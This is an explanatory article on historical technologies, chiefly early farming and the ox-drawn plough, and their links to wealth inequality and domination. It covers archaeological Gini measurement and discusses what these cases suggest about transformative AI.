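# Technologies that increased inequality and domination: historical cases and what they suggest about transformative AI

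## The claim, and how inequality and domination are measured

Archaeologists, anthropologists and economic historians have linked several technologies to lasting divisions between people. The usual examples are the ox-drawn plough, writing, the war horse, firearms and the steam-powered factory. They argue that each one made some households much richer than their neighbours or gave some people the means to rule others. Writers on artificial intelligence cite these cases as precedents because many of them expect AI to change society as much as farming or industry did.

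The strong form of the claim is that disruptive technologies tend to concentrate wealth and power, and the weak form is that they do so only under certain conditions and for a time. If the strong form is right, gaps in wealth and power should widen in most places that adopt a new technology. If only the weak form is right, they should widen in some places and not others, depending on something identifiable, such as a shortage of land or the form of government.

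Feinman, Cervantes Quequezana and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing grand narratives of economic inequality across time*, tested this against a large worldwide sample of ancient house sizes. Their conclusion is closer to the weak claim, since they propose differences in governance as one key factor in how far wealth inequality appeared. According to a blunter statement on their study in SciTechDaily, technology and population growth can raise the potential for inequality, but people have limited that potential through systems of governance and through levelling mechanisms, which are customs or options that keep inequality down, such as sharing, burying wealth with the dead, or moving away. That statement disputes the view that great disparities are inevitable, which is easier to refute than the strong claim because the strong claim describes a tendency and allows exceptions. Defenders of the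 weak claim can explain away any counterexample by adding another condition, so the claim has content only if they name the conditions before they look at the cases.

### Wealth, rule and conquest

Discussions of technology and inequality often conflate three outcomes: wealth inequality within a society, the rule of some of its members over the rest, and the conquest of one society by another. Wealth inequality is the uneven spread of material possessions among a society's households. Domination, which covers both rule and conquest, is the lasting power of some people to command, tax, enslave or exclude others.

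Scholars have long disputed whether wealth and political power go together. Kohler, Bogaard and Ortman (2025), in *Introducing the Special Feature on housing differences and inequality*, trace the dispute to Max Weber, who treated class, status and political party as separate sources of division, and Karl Marx, who expected economic power to bring the others with it. Archaeologists still disagree along these lines. Timothy Pauketat argues that leaders in the Mississippian societies of eastern North America owed their power more to uniting followers and beliefs than to accumulating goods. Jelmer Eerkens, working on Owens Valley in California, argues that private ownership of exotic goods came first and eroded egalitarian norms, after which communities let certain individuals decide for everyone. Kohler and colleagues treat economic and political differences separately so that they can study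 how the two are related. They also point to Teotihuacan in Mexico and Mohenjo Daro in the Indus valley, which belonged to large polities but had moderate to fairly low inequality in housing.

Conquest can also increase domination without increasing wealth inequality among the conquerors. Suppose mounted raiders seize a neighbouring valley and share the plunder equally among their households. Inequality among the raiders falls a little, but the valley's people lose their independence. Researchers who studied only the raiders' houses would miss that loss.

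### The Gini coefficient

Most of the quantitative evidence on wealth comes as a Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality from 0 (all households equal) to 1 (one household has everything). The Italian statistician Corrado Gini introduced it in 1912. Crema, Fochesato and colleagues (2025), in *Toward multiscalar measures of inequality in archaeology*, define it as the average absolute difference between all pairs of observations, divided by the mean and then by two. For n households with holdings x and mean holding x̄:

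G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

Five houses of 40, 40, 50, 60 and 110 square metres have a mean size of 60. The differences in size within the ten possible pairs add up to 320 square metres. The formula counts each pair twice and also compares every house with itself, which makes 640 square metres over 25 comparisons, or 25.6 on average. Dividing that by twice the mean, 120, gives a Gini coefficient of about 0.21.

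With only five houses, this figure is too low, because the formula cannot give a result above (n − 1)/n, where n is the number of houses. Even if one family held all the floor space, the result would be only 0.8. The usual correction multiplies the figure by n/(n − 1), here 5/4, which gives 0.27. For a hundred houses, the correction raises the figure by only about 1%.

*Five thousand years of inequality in the Carpathian Basin* repeats the common criticism that populations with very different internal structures can share one Gini value. Five houses of 20, 60, 60, 60 and 100 square metres also have a Gini of 0.21, but this village has one small house, three equal medium-sized ones and one large one, while the earlier example had one large house and four modest ones. A historian studying domination would want to know which of these structures a village had, and the Gini value alone doesn't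 show that.

Small samples add uncertainty as well as bias. Fochesato and Bowles (2026), in *Accounting for uncertainty and bias in archaeological and historical evidence*, tested this on the Florentine tax register of 1427, which covers 7,997 households. They repeatedly drew random samples of 70 households and compared each sample's Gini with the full register's. The sample Ginis averaged 98 per cent of the true value, and 95 per cent of them fell between 83 and 120 per cent of it. Samples of eight graves from the Columbia Plateau in North America also came close on average, but ranged from 61 to 133 per cent. A small random sample is therefore usable, if imprecise, but excavators seldom have one. They tend to find and dig the grandest buildings, and Crema and colleagues show by simulation that this can push the Gini too high.

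### Houses, storerooms and graves

Archaeologists can't measure the wealth of a Bronze Age household directly, so they use the size of its house, because floor plans survive well. Kohler and colleagues describe the Global Dynamics of Inequality (GINI) project's database of about 53,000 residential buildings from around 4,000 settlements. In most of these societies, members of a household farmed, ate and owned property together, and excavators have recorded house dimensions since archaeology began. Written records allow a few checks on estimates from house size. On the Greek island of Delos, inscriptions give a wealth Gini of 0.51 and house areas give 0.54. For Aztec Tenochtitlan, Spanish colonial documents give an income Gini of 0.8 and house areas, including palaces, give 0.75.

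The Tenochtitlan check concerns income, and there is reason to think that house size mostly tracks income. Ortman, Bogaard and colleagues (2025), in *Changes in agglomeration and productivity are poor predictors of inequality*, found that a preindustrial settlement with twice as many houses had about 2.2 times the total floor area, almost exactly what models of cities predict for flows such as income. They also found that storage took up a smaller share of larger houses. They attribute this to richer households turning bulky surplus into money, valuables or debts owed to them, which take up little room. Since wealth is generally more unequal than income, a Gini from house areas is best read as a minimum for wealth inequality.

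Household size complicates the use of house size as a measure of wealth. A big house may hold a rich family or simply a large one, and many residents of elite houses were servants. Somewhat reassuringly, Ortman and colleagues found that in small-scale societies extended families had larger houses but not necessarily more unequal ones. *100 generations of wealth equality after the Neolithic transitions* adds that whole settlements tend to share customs such as keeping animals indoors, so comparing houses within a settlement largely cancels out their effect. House size does not work as a measure everywhere. *But some were more equal than others*, a study of the Neolithic town of Çatalhöyük in Turkey, left building size out of its comparison of houses, along with other evidence that the researchers found hard to interpret or only loosely tied to social and economic differences.

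Floor plans also omit people who had no house, and they don't show whether occupants were owners or tenants. Fochesato and Bowles correct for the missing households with a simple formula. If a fraction z of households own nothing, and the Gini among the rest is G, the full Gini is z + G(1 − z). Adding one houseless family to the five houses above makes z one sixth and raises the Gini from 0.21 to 0.34. For most ancient societies, however, z is an educated guess.

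Storage space reflects material wealth better than living space does, since a family has little use for a tenth room but can always fill another granary. Living space therefore understates inequality, and Fochesato and Bowles use storage as their benchmark, though far fewer sites preserve it. Grave goods are more widely available but overstate inequality, because mourners use burials for display and because graves show differences between individuals that partly even out when people pair off into households. At Khafajah in southern Mesopotamia, the Gini is 0.78 for grave goods and 0.54 for storage. To make the sources comparable, Fochesato and Bowles multiply house-based Ginis by 1.52 on average and grave-based ones by 0.74.

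These adjustments can nearly eliminate a large apparent difference in inequality. Houses at Tell Bderi, a Mesopotamian settlement of the third millennium BCE, give a raw Gini of about 0.31, while graves from Akkadian Mesopotamia, late in the same millennium, give 0.80. After adjustment, the estimates are 0.71 and 0.70. Both have wide margins, roughly 0.5 to 0.9, and the conversion factors rest on a handful of sites, so the close agreement is partly luck. Still, it would be rash to compare a house-based figure from one region with a grave-based figure from another and attribute the gap to a technology. Comparing houses with houses in the same region is much safer.

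Ginis for single sites also miss inequality between settlements. If every house in one village is 40 square metres and every house in another is 80, and the villages have equal numbers of houses, each has a Gini of 0, but the two together have a Gini of 0.17. Crema and colleagues found that in 42 of 58 regional groups, the regional Gini exceeded the average for single sites by more than chance would produce. The gap was wider where settlements formed a hierarchy of towns and villages. A technology that enriched one town at the expense of its hinterland could therefore have little effect on the Ginis for single sites.

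Even refined versions of these measures cannot capture power that does not take the form of wealth. If a king takes a fifth of every household's harvest, the Gini among those households does not change, because the formula depends only on proportions. The king's palace may show up in the data if excavators find it and count it as a residence. Evidence of everyone else's subjection has to come from texts, fortifications, skeletons, or the genetic record of who left descendants.

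### Why cause is hard to establish

Even when a rise in inequality is well measured, the technology that appeared alongside it may have contributed little. New tools, denser population, war and the state often arrive within a few centuries of one another, and archaeological dates are frequently too coarse to put them in order. They also affect one another. In the model in *The economics of early inequality*, better technology or climate raises output, population grows, and the first comers close the best sites to outsiders. An elite forms within those sites only later. Crowding is the direct cause of inequality in this model, and a better climate would have the same result as better technology. The link between war and inequality also changed over time. Kohler and colleagues, summarising *War both reduced and increased inequality over the past ten thousand years*, report that before about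 6,000 years ago fortified sites were no more unequal than open ones, and often slightly less so. Later, especially in western Asia, they were more unequal.

Inequality may also cause societies to adopt a technology, rather than the other way around. A ruler who already collects taxes can afford cavalry horses and has a use for written accounts, so horses and writing will turn up in unequal societies whether or not they made them unequal. Researchers can sometimes rule out one direction of causation. *Housing inequality and settlement persistence are associated across the archaeological record* reports that longer-lived settlements tend to be more unequal, but finds no link between how long a place had already existed and its inequality, so survival alone did not cause the inequality. Natural experiments provide better evidence, but they are rare. In these, a historical accident gives a technology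 to some places and not others, which lets researchers estimate its effect. The choice of cases is also a problem, because lists of precedents seldom include technologies that spread wealth.

### Transformative AI and the size of the comparison

Transformative AI means AI that would change society on a scale comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined it this way in 2016, but later writers have used the term for much smaller changes. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2022) tries to clarify the term by distinguishing three levels of transformation. All involve "practically irreversible" change, which no group could undo even with the will, knowledge and resources to try.

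- **Narrowly transformative AI** would change one domain for good, such as warfare or education. Their historical parallel is the effect of nuclear weapons on war.
- **Transformative AI**, in their narrower use of the phrase, would reach most important aspects of life, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did.
- **Radically transformative AI** would be extreme enough to shift the basic measures of human progress and well-being, or to reverse trends that people had thought permanent. The parallels are the agricultural and industrial revolutions, so Karnofsky's definition belongs at this level.

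The levels matter because most of the historical cases are smaller than the change they are supposed to predict. The war horse changed fighting and transport, which puts it closer on this scale to nuclear weapons than to the coming of agriculture. Its role in helping some peoples dominate others is evidence about technologies of that size, and applying that evidence to a change in the whole economy requires a further argument. A larger change also need not be a more unequal one. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone rank technologies by the breadth and extremity of their effects, and neither determines who receives the gains. The top level has only two precedents, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone see no consensus that any single technology brought about either of them alone.

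## The first farmers and their long period of modest inequality

The traditional explanation of inequality starts with farming. Foragers eat most of what they gather within days, but grain farmers harvest once or twice a year and have to store food until the next crop. Someone has to own the stored grain, so farming strengthens private property. Families with better fields or more workers then store more, lend to their neighbours in bad years and pass the advantage to their children, until owners and dependants form separate classes. Friedrich Engels published an influential version of this surplus theory in *The Origin of the Family, Private Property and the State* (1884), arguing that herds were the first private wealth.

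*100 generations of wealth equality after the Neolithic transitions*, by Tim Kerig and colleagues, describes conservative and progressive versions of the theory. Conservative versions hold that inequality helps large societies coordinate, while progressive versions hold that it leads to conflict and collapse. Both assume that a few people will end up with most of any surplus. Kerig's team disagree, because people can share a surplus equally, and households can choose not to produce one. Suppose a family needs 1,000 kilograms of grain a year and a better method cuts the work from 200 days to 150. If the family still works 200 days, it will have about 330 kilograms to spare. If it stops at 150, it gains fifty free days but has no surplus to accumulate. On this view, a surplus is necessary for large differences in wealth but not sufficient. If it were sufficient, inequality should have risen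 fairly soon after people began to farm.

### Two thousand years on either side of farming

Kerig's team tested the timing with house sizes from the GINI project, using only settlements with at least five houses of about the same date. They looked at crops, herding, and animal traction (using oxen or other animals to pull ploughs and loads). Regional specialists judged when each practice became common, not when it first appeared. Crops counted as common once they made up more than half of the plants people produced. In nine regions, the team then compared Gini coefficients from the 2,000 years before that date with those from the 2,000 years after it. They also examined six regional cases that had data for at least the first thousand years after farming became common.

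Median Ginis mostly fell between 0.2 and 0.3, both before and after. They were slightly higher in western Asia and Cyprus, and a few outlying sites pulled up the figures for south-eastern Europe. To estimate the change, the team used a regression model suited to quantities that lie between 0 and 1. In simplified notation, the typical Gini μ in a region follows

ln(μ / (1 − μ)) = a + bk

where k is 0 for sites from before the innovation and 1 for later sites, a sets the region's starting level, and b is the change. With a typical Gini of 0.25 at the start, a b of 0.3 would raise it to 0.31. A second equation of the same kind tracks how closely the sites cluster around the typical value.

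The model gives each b a 90% credible interval, a range that has a 90% probability of containing the true value if the model is right. That interval included zero for all three innovations in every region. A separate search for turning points in western Asia and Europe also found no clear match with the arrival of traction.

An interval for b that includes zero may still allow a large rise in inequality, depending on its width. Suppose two regions both start with a Gini of 0.25. In one, the interval runs from −1 to 1, so the later Gini could be anywhere from 0.11 to 0.48, and a large rise is possible. In the other, it runs from −0.1 to 0.1, so the later Gini lies between 0.23 and 0.27, and a large rise is very unlikely. Kerig's team place the Andes, which have few sites, in the first situation and the typical Gini in western Asia and Cyprus in the second. Because farming began early in western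 Asia, the surplus theory implies that a rise was most likely there, so the result there is more informative than a tally of results across the nine regions.

The team also looked at 50% intervals, which miss the true value half the time and so give only hints. These suggest that Ginis rose after crops became common, worldwide and especially in the Americas, and mostly fell after herding and traction. Kerig and his colleagues conclude that innovation tended, if anything, to equalise wealth. The intervals are too weak to support that conclusion, which also fits poorly with the result for crops. It is safer to conclude that there was no large and general rise in inequality within 2,000 years.

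Two features of the test limit that reading. It pools two millennia, so it would understate a rise confined to the last few centuries. The team also saw no sign that land was scarce in this period, so the test doesn't show how farming affects inequality once land becomes scarce. A rival theory, which treats the ox-drawn plough as the turning point, depends on that scarcity.

### Growth that reaches some households and not others

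If farming raised output without raising inequality, the link between the two may be weak in general. Ortman and colleagues looked for this link across the whole GINI database. They compared inequality with settlement size, average household output, and the output a household could expect without the benefits of living in a large settlement. Inequality rose somewhat with all three, but most of the variation in inequality between societies was unrelated to them.

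They found a much closer relationship when they looked at whose income grew. Within each region and period, they ranked the houses by size, split them into ten equal groups, and measured how much each group's typical house had grown by the next period. Inequality widened where the larger houses grew faster and narrowed where the smaller ones did. For example, two households with 10 and 20 sacks of grain have a Gini of 0.17. If both double their harvest, the Gini stays the same, but if they reach 20 and 25 sacks, it falls to 0.06.

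As Ortman and colleagues acknowledge, this is close to a mathematical truth, so it can't explain why the rich pulled ahead in one place and not in another. The more informative finding is that the pattern had no connection with overall growth. Living standards rose about as often when the top gained most as when the bottom did. They rose while inequality fell in several places, including Archaic Greece, the Late Preclassic Maya region and the early villages of the US Southwest. However, the data follow ranks rather than families, so they wouldn't show a rich household losing its place to a poor one.

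### Unequal storerooms at Çatalhöyük

Regional averages can hide substantial inequality within a town. Between several hundred and a few thousand farmers lived at Çatalhöyük, in central Turkey, in the seventh millennium BCE. Their mudbrick houses were packed so tightly that many people came and went across the roofs. Katheryn Twiss and colleagues compared twenty of these houses by their storage, grinding tools, wall paintings, burials and imported goods in *But some were more equal than others*.

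Every house with enough plant samples contained a similar range of cereals, pulses, and fruits or nuts, and chemical traces in the bones of men and women suggest that they ate nearly the same diet. Storage space was much less equal. In one neighbourhood of nine houses from the town's middle phase (about 6700–6500 BCE), one house had 29.5 square metres of side rooms for storing crops, another had 2.3, and a third had none. Only three of the nine houses had grinding tools. One had twelve, though other households may have contributed some of them when the community ritually closed and burned the building.

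These advantages did not produce a ruling group. The house with the largest storerooms had a single burial under its floor and no imported shells. The house with twelve grinding tools had below-average storage but 39 burials, 48 paintings and 223 imported shells. By the late phase, differences in grinding capacity had dropped sharply. Twiss and colleagues found no sign that any household's advantage became permanent, but their samples are too small to rule this out. Only four of the houses are early, and the three late ones were built one on top of another on the same plot.

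The way people farmed may explain much of this. Archaeologists have found no solid evidence of animal traction at Çatalhöyük in these phases, and farming there was labour-limited, meaning that output depended more on how much work a household could do than on how much land it held. A family with several strong adults would do well for some years and then less well as they aged or left, and this advantage was harder to pass on than a field.

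### How villages may have kept wealth level

The residents may also have deliberately limited inequality. As storage and grinding capacity became more unequal in the middle phase, grave goods became more equal, and Twiss and colleagues suggest that people used funerals to stop differences in income from becoming differences in rank. Other researchers found that some households deliberately destroyed valuable grinding stones, so heirs could not inherit them. Any such effort was only partly successful, because imported shells and wall-mounted animal skulls became more unequally distributed over the same period.

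As a living comparison, Kerig's team describe six gardening communities in New Guinea, similar in size to many early farming villages, whose house sizes have an average Gini of 0.25. In communities that farmed least intensively, leading men won their standing through war, hunting and ritual, and had no more wealth than others. Where people farmed more intensively, "big men" handled far more pigs and shell valuables than their neighbours but gave most of them away, because giving earned them a following. Their houses were hardly larger than anyone else's. Wealth inequality could therefore be low even where prestige and influence were markedly unequal.

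Archaeologists can detect only some of these customs. They can recognise wealth that people buried, burned or smashed, but find it much harder to tell whether a feast redistributed food or merely advertised the host, and help for the poorest households leaves almost no trace. Kerig's team concede that nobody has quantified how much levelling customs mattered. A low Gini might reflect strong customs, a surplus too small to fight over, or families that preferred free time, and archaeologists cannot tell which from house sizes.

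### High inequality without ploughs in the US Southwest

People can also escape a powerful neighbour by moving away, and there is better evidence for this. The Pueblo societies of the northern US Southwest grew maize without ploughs or draught animals. From the late 800s CE, many of them came under the influence of Chaco Canyon, in present-day New Mexico, where people built Great Houses far larger than any earlier buildings. Kohler, Bird and colleagues (2023), in *Wealth inequality in the prehispanic northern US Southwest*, found that house-size Ginis rose markedly across the region after about 900. In the central Mesa Verde area, to the north, they fell at first, then rose in the mid-1000s as Chaco's influence reached the area.

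Kohler and colleagues trace this to two developments. Some maize fields were much better than others, so village families that held on to good ones could pull ahead. And leaving became harder as the land filled up. To measure this, they divided the Southwest into 691,200 cells of just under a square kilometre and used tree rings to estimate which cells were warm and wet enough for maize in each year. They then calculated what they call "room to walk":

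room to walk = (share of occupied cells suited to maize) − (share of all cells suited to maize)

In a hypothetical landscape where 40% of cells suit maize, if 95% of occupied cells suit it, farmers are choosing freely and the result is 0.55 (0.95 − 0.40). If crowding pushes some farmers onto poor land and the share of occupied cells that suit maize falls to 70%, the result is 0.30. The real measure fell steadily as Chaco expanded. People also began to stay in one place longer. Until about 1020, a house in a small hamlet typically lasted less than a generation, so parents had little chance to hand down a good field.

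According to Kohler and colleagues, by about 1030 Chaco was changing from a system that moved food around and kept the peace into one that coerced tribute. Drought in the mid-1100s weakened Chaco, and by about 1280 farmers had left the northern Pueblo country amid widespread violence.

The timing fits, but a correlation in one region can't show that crowding caused the inequality, and Kohler and colleagues say that such conditions produced inequality only when ambitious leaders exploited them. The regional rise also depends heavily on counting the Great Houses as homes. Still, the case is evidence against any theory in which only ploughs or draught animals could produce high inequality among farmers. It also qualifies the optimistic reading of the first 2,000 years, since the early villages may have stayed fairly equal partly because anyone could leave.

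### The health of early farmers

Farming may have harmed people even where it left them equal, because hunger and infection can affect a whole village. In the 1980s, researchers comparing skeletons found that adults were generally shorter after the change to agriculture and had more signs of bone disease. Later studies have largely confirmed this, according to *Evolution of Lactase Persistence*, although in a few places height held steady or briefly rose. The usual explanation is that early farmers ate a narrower diet, faced a greater risk of famine, and lived in permanent settlements where infections spread. *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming* (Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock, 2016) examines 407 adult foragers and farmers from central and south-eastern Europe and describes stunted growth followed by some 6,000 years of gradual recovery.

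The evidence on workload is less direct. Farmers' leg bones were often weaker than foragers', which researchers used to take as a sign that farmers were less active. *Contemporary small-scale subsistence populations offer unique insights into human musculoskeletal health* casts doubt on that interpretation using data on living people. Subsistence farmers today are moderately to highly active, sometimes more so than foragers, and their children generally start work younger. Among the Agta of the Philippines, who both forage and farm, people who spend more time farming have less sedentary leisure time.

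Anyone who infers past health from skeletons faces a problem that James Wood and colleagues named the osteological paradox in 1992. Most marks of disease take time to form, so a person has to survive an illness for a while to show them. Suppose a disease strikes 100 children in each of two villages. In the first, 60 die within days and leave unmarked skeletons, while 40 recover with marked bones. In the second, 10 die within days and 90 recover with marked bones. The second village's cemetery will eventually hold more than twice as many marked skeletons, so it will look far sicker even though the village was healthier.

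*From Optimism to Opportunity* (McFadden, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) identifies two main sources of the paradox. People differ in frailty in ways that their bones do not show, and those who died at a given age were probably sicker than those who survived it. The paper reports that most researchers mention the paradox as a caveat and then interpret their data as before. It is better to check whether people with a given mark died younger than people without it. O'Donnell and Moes did this for Ancestral Pueblo skeletons and found that people with enamel defects, which form when illness or hunger interrupts a child's growth, had a higher risk of death. Among children from medieval Ireland, however, those with more marks of stress tended to survive longer, so the same mark can indicate frailty in one population and resilience in another. McFadden and colleagues propose simulating whole populations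 to learn which hidden differences could mislead researchers, and by how much.

The Pueblo result is relevant to Chaco because Kohler and colleagues cite evidence that childhood enamel defects became about 25% more frequent between roughly 800 and 1100. Among the Ancestral Pueblo, people with these defects tended to die younger, so the increase is more likely to reflect worsening conditions than better survival, though part of it could be due to more sick children living long enough to show the defects. Adult life expectancy in the Southwest also fell between about 1000 and 1150. Elsewhere, the evidence that the first farmers became shorter is fairly secure, but how much sicker they were is uncertain.

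### Graeber and Wengrow against a single path

The slow and uneven record has encouraged broader criticism of the idea that farming leads to hierarchy. In *The Dawn of Everything* (2021), the anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow argue that foragers had not all lived in small, equal bands, and that farming did not "mark an irreversible step towards inequality" (quoted in Fischer 2023, *Book Review*). They point out that people domesticated plants independently in some 15 to 20 parts of the world, and that none of these regions moved directly from crops to states. The change took 3,000 years in northern China and about 5,000 in Mexico, and some people reversed it. Around 3300 BCE the inhabitants of Britain gave up growing cereals and gathered hazelnuts, though they still kept pigs and cattle. In Graeber and Wengrow's view, people experimented with different ways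 of living and could refuse the ones they disliked. They ask how humanity later "got stuck" in permanent hierarchy.

The historian Walter Scheidel accepts most of these facts but rejects the conclusion. In *Resetting History's Dial?* (2022), he argues that if full dependence on farming took millennia to develop, we should not expect inequality to have developed any faster, and that people can still be trapped by a gradual change. He notes that the earliest large states all arose in regions where people had domesticated crops early. In regions where such states did not arise, the local crops stored badly, were hard for outsiders to seize, or yielded little. He also accuses Graeber and Wengrow of playing down population growth, geography and war because they want the past to show that people can choose their institutions.

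Much of the disagreement is about North America. Graeber and Wengrow treat the Americas as the only truly independent comparison with Eurasia. At Cahokia, in present-day Illinois, perhaps 15,000 people lived under a powerful elite. The inhabitants abandoned the city in the fourteenth century, and Graeber and Wengrow believe that many of their successors deliberately built societies without overlords. Scheidel replies that early centres collapsed all over the world, and that discontented farmers in North America could disperse because the land was sparsely populated and there were no horses. In Central America and the Andes, the first states appeared some 7,000 years after the first crops. Farming began later in eastern North America, and Europeans arrived before a comparable period had passed.

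That last reply makes the theory harder to test, because with a delay of 7,000 years almost any region without a state can count as one that had not finished. But the 2,000 years that Kerig's team studied are too short to refute him, since he claims only that farming led to hierarchy in the very long run. Their result does show that something besides farming had to change first, and the Pueblo evidence suggests that part of the change was that people had fewer places to move to. People in the central Mesa Verde seem to have resisted Chaco for more than a century, much as Graeber and Wengrow would expect. By the time Chaco expanded towards them, after about 1030, they had far fewer places left to go.

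## The ox-drawn plough and lasting wealth inequality

Bowles and Fochesato (2024), in *The Origins of Enduring Economic Inequality*, argue that the ox-drawn plough made land scarce in western Eurasia (Europe, the Mediterranean lands and Mesopotamia). In the US Southwest, by contrast, good land became scarce as the population grew. The plough let a few households work far more land than their neighbours, and early states and slavery later made the resulting gap last. Bowles and Fochesato call inequality "enduring" when wide gaps between rich and poor households persist for centuries, even if different families are rich at different times.

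### How an ox team changed a farm

The first farmers in this region worked small plots with hoes, weeding and manuring them closely, and got high yields per hectare. Some used ageing milk cows to pull a plough, according to the University of Oxford's *Roots of inequality traced back to Neolithic ox-drawn plows*, but a family's harvest still depended mainly on how many hours its members could work, which did not differ much between families. Specialised plough oxen made harvests depend less on labour. With a team, a household could prepare an estimated two to fifteen times as much land, depending on conditions.

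Few households had the means to keep a team of oxen. Oxen took a long time to train, and early Mesopotamian texts show that a team working barley fields ate about as much grain as the farmer kept back for seed. A farmer also needed two animals, a yoke and roughly five hectares before ploughing with oxen was worthwhile. The first adopters were therefore probably households that already had more than their neighbours. Even at Çatalhöyük, a fairly equal town, Bowles and Fochesato estimate that the richest household held three times the average wealth in the middle of the seventh millennium BCE.

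Once a household has a team of oxen, an extra field is worth more to it than to a neighbour with a hoe. The neighbour may willingly trade the field for grain or other goods, so land can start to concentrate without force. As other wealthy households acquire oxen, land becomes more valuable. Because harvesting still takes many workers, a household with oxen can plough more land than it can harvest alone, so it hires people who have given up their fields or takes them on as tenants. They could leave and farm elsewhere with hoes, but they would probably be worse off than if they accepted the ox owner's terms.

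The owner gains land and animals, which are much easier to accumulate and leave to his children than strength or skill. In an article from his research centre, the Santa Fe Institute, Bowles calls the ox and plough "a Neolithic robot" because they replaced labour and enriched their owners.

One part of this account is puzzling. A plough farmer uses much more land per worker, and an extra hectare is usually worth less to someone who already has plenty. Bowles and Fochesato resolve the puzzle with a formula that they developed with the archaeologist Amy Bogaard:

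Q = B(T + m)^φ (L + x)^(1 − φ)

Here Q is the harvest, T is the land in hectares, and L is the hours of human work. Manure, m, counts as extra land, and the work of oxen, x, counts as extra hours. B is the general productivity of the method, and φ, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the harvest depends on land. The formula implies that one more hectare is worth this many hours of labour:

[φ / (1 − φ)] × [(L + x) / (T + m)]

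A hypothetical family works 2,000 hours with hoes on one hectare, manured so well that it counts as two. If φ is 0.2, another unmanured hectare is worth 250 hours of labour to the family. If the family instead has five unmanured hectares and oxen that add the equivalent of 8,000 hours, another hectare is worth 500 hours, even though the family has five times as much land. If the harvest also depends more on land under the new method, so that φ is 0.6, another hectare is worth 3,000 hours.

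Bowles and Fochesato's result requires oxen to save a great deal of labour, or φ to be higher on ploughed land. If the oxen did the equivalent of only 3,000 hours and φ stayed at 0.2, a hectare would still be worth 250 hours. Modern farm studies support a higher φ on ploughed land. Estimates of an equivalent figure range from 0.11 for hoe farmers in the Gambia in the 1940s to 0.68 for cereal farms in India in the 1950s.

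### Inheritance and luck

A household that gains land will have no lasting advantage if its children lose it. Bowles and Fochesato use a model of wealth across generations in which lasting inequality depends on how much parents pass on and how much luck intervenes. If w is the natural logarithm of a household's wealth and wₚ that of its parents, then

w = βwₚ + (1 − β)w̄ + λ

where w̄ is the mean of log wealth and λ is a random shock, such as a bumper harvest, a theft or a cattle disease. The coefficient β is the intergenerational transmission of wealth. If one set of parents is 10% richer than another and β is 0.5, their children will be about 5% richer on average.

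The middle term is the same for everyone, so it adds nothing to inequality. The variance of the children's log wealth is β² times the variance among their parents, plus the variance of the shocks. Inequality stops changing when both generations have the same variance, which gives

σ²(w) = σ²(λ) / (1 − β²)

The long-run variance is thus the variance of the shocks multiplied by 1/(1 − β²). This multiplier is about 1.29 with a β of 0.476 and about 2.78 with a hypothetical β of 0.8, so the same shocks produce more than twice the variance. Advantages also last longer when β is higher. Three generations after a family has four times the typical wealth, its descendants will on average be about 16% above the typical level with a β of 0.476, but will still have about twice the typical wealth with a β of 0.8. If β reaches 1, shocks never fade and inequality keeps growing.

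The figure of 0.476 comes from Monique Borgerhoff Mulder and colleagues (2009), a team of anthropologists and economists that included Bowles. They compared the wealth of parents and grown children in small-scale societies, and separated material wealth from social ties and from personal qualities such as health and strength. The figure is the average for material wealth, but averages differ greatly between ways of life. Bowles and Fochesato report 0.089 for hoe farmers, from three populations, and 0.605 for plough farmers and herders. These give multipliers of about 1.01 and 1.58.

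Tools may not be the main reason for that difference. In more than two-thirds of 83 hoe-farming societies in a standard anthropological sample, children did not customarily inherit from their own parents. Property often went back to a wider kin group, and costly funeral feasts and marriage payments used up some of rich families' wealth. A society could therefore raise β by changing its inheritance rules without changing its tools. But the anthropologist Jack Goody and the archaeologist Andrew Sherratt linked tools to inheritance, arguing that ploughing made land the main thing to inherit.

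Inheritance is also only part of the explanation. Bowles and Fochesato used these values of β and their estimates of ancient inequality to explain why stateless land-limited societies, where land or another material asset was the scarce input, were more unequal than labour-limited ones. They attributed 35% of the difference to stronger transmission, 52% to larger shocks, and the remaining 13% to the combination of the two. They had no direct record of the shocks, so they calculated them from what transmission left unexplained, and any error in the other figures affects this estimate.

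Still, plough farmers may have faced larger shocks than hoe farmers, because they relied on fewer crops and animals, did less hunting and gathering, and lived in denser settlements where disease spread more easily. They probably also shared less. In five modern hoe-farming populations, people outside the immediate family ate more than a third of the food a family produced.

### The evidence from 185 estimates

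Bowles and Fochesato collected 185 Gini estimates of wealth inequality in western Eurasia from the last ice age to the Roman Empire, based on houses, storage space, land and grave goods. To make the estimates comparable, they adjusted for the type of wealth, the size of the sample and the population, and people who owned nothing. Before about 3300 BCE, only a few sites come close to later levels of inequality, but from around 3000 BCE high inequality becomes normal. Their benchmark for later societies is 0.695, the average of 182 estimates for states between 300 BCE and 2000 CE in which slavery did not play a major role in production.

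They then sorted the sites by type of farming. Weed seeds among the crop remains show how intensively people tended their fields, and chemical traces in the grain show whether they used manure. Evidence of animal traction, terracing or irrigation suggests that land was worth a large investment.

| Type of society | Sites | Mean adjusted Gini |
|---|---|---|
| Labour-limited, no state | 90 | 0.355 |
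| Land-limited, no state | 16 | 0.577 |
| Land-limited, with an early "proto-state" | 45 | 0.706 |

To test whether the difference between the first two groups could be chance, they shuffled the site labels thousands of times. A gap as large as the real one almost never appeared (p = 0.0001). However, most of the land-limited sites are later, so something else that changed over time might explain the gap. A better comparison is between sites from 5100 to 3900 BCE, when both types existed: 64 labour-limited sites averaged 0.341 and 8 land-limited ones averaged 0.473.

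That comparison is weaker evidence about ploughs than it seems, because Bowles and Fochesato call a society land-limited if any material asset, not only land, was the main constraint on people's livelihoods. Their earliest land-limited sites are in present-day Bulgaria, where the scarce asset was copper or salt. The earliest sites where farmland was the scarce asset are in Mesopotamia, from about 4400 BCE. The early evidence therefore supports a general link between inequality and scarce assets better than it supports a special role for the plough.

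Burials at five land-limited sites in north-east Thailand have a mean Gini of 0.458, against 0.326 at nine labour-limited ones, but the plough alone did not start either of the region's two rises in inequality. The first came when a few families controlled a trade route for bronze and other exotic goods. Their wealth lasted about eight generations and then shrank, probably because bronze became easier to get. The second came much later, when weaker monsoons forced people to irrigate their rice. Inequality fell between the two rises, so it did not simply increase with time.

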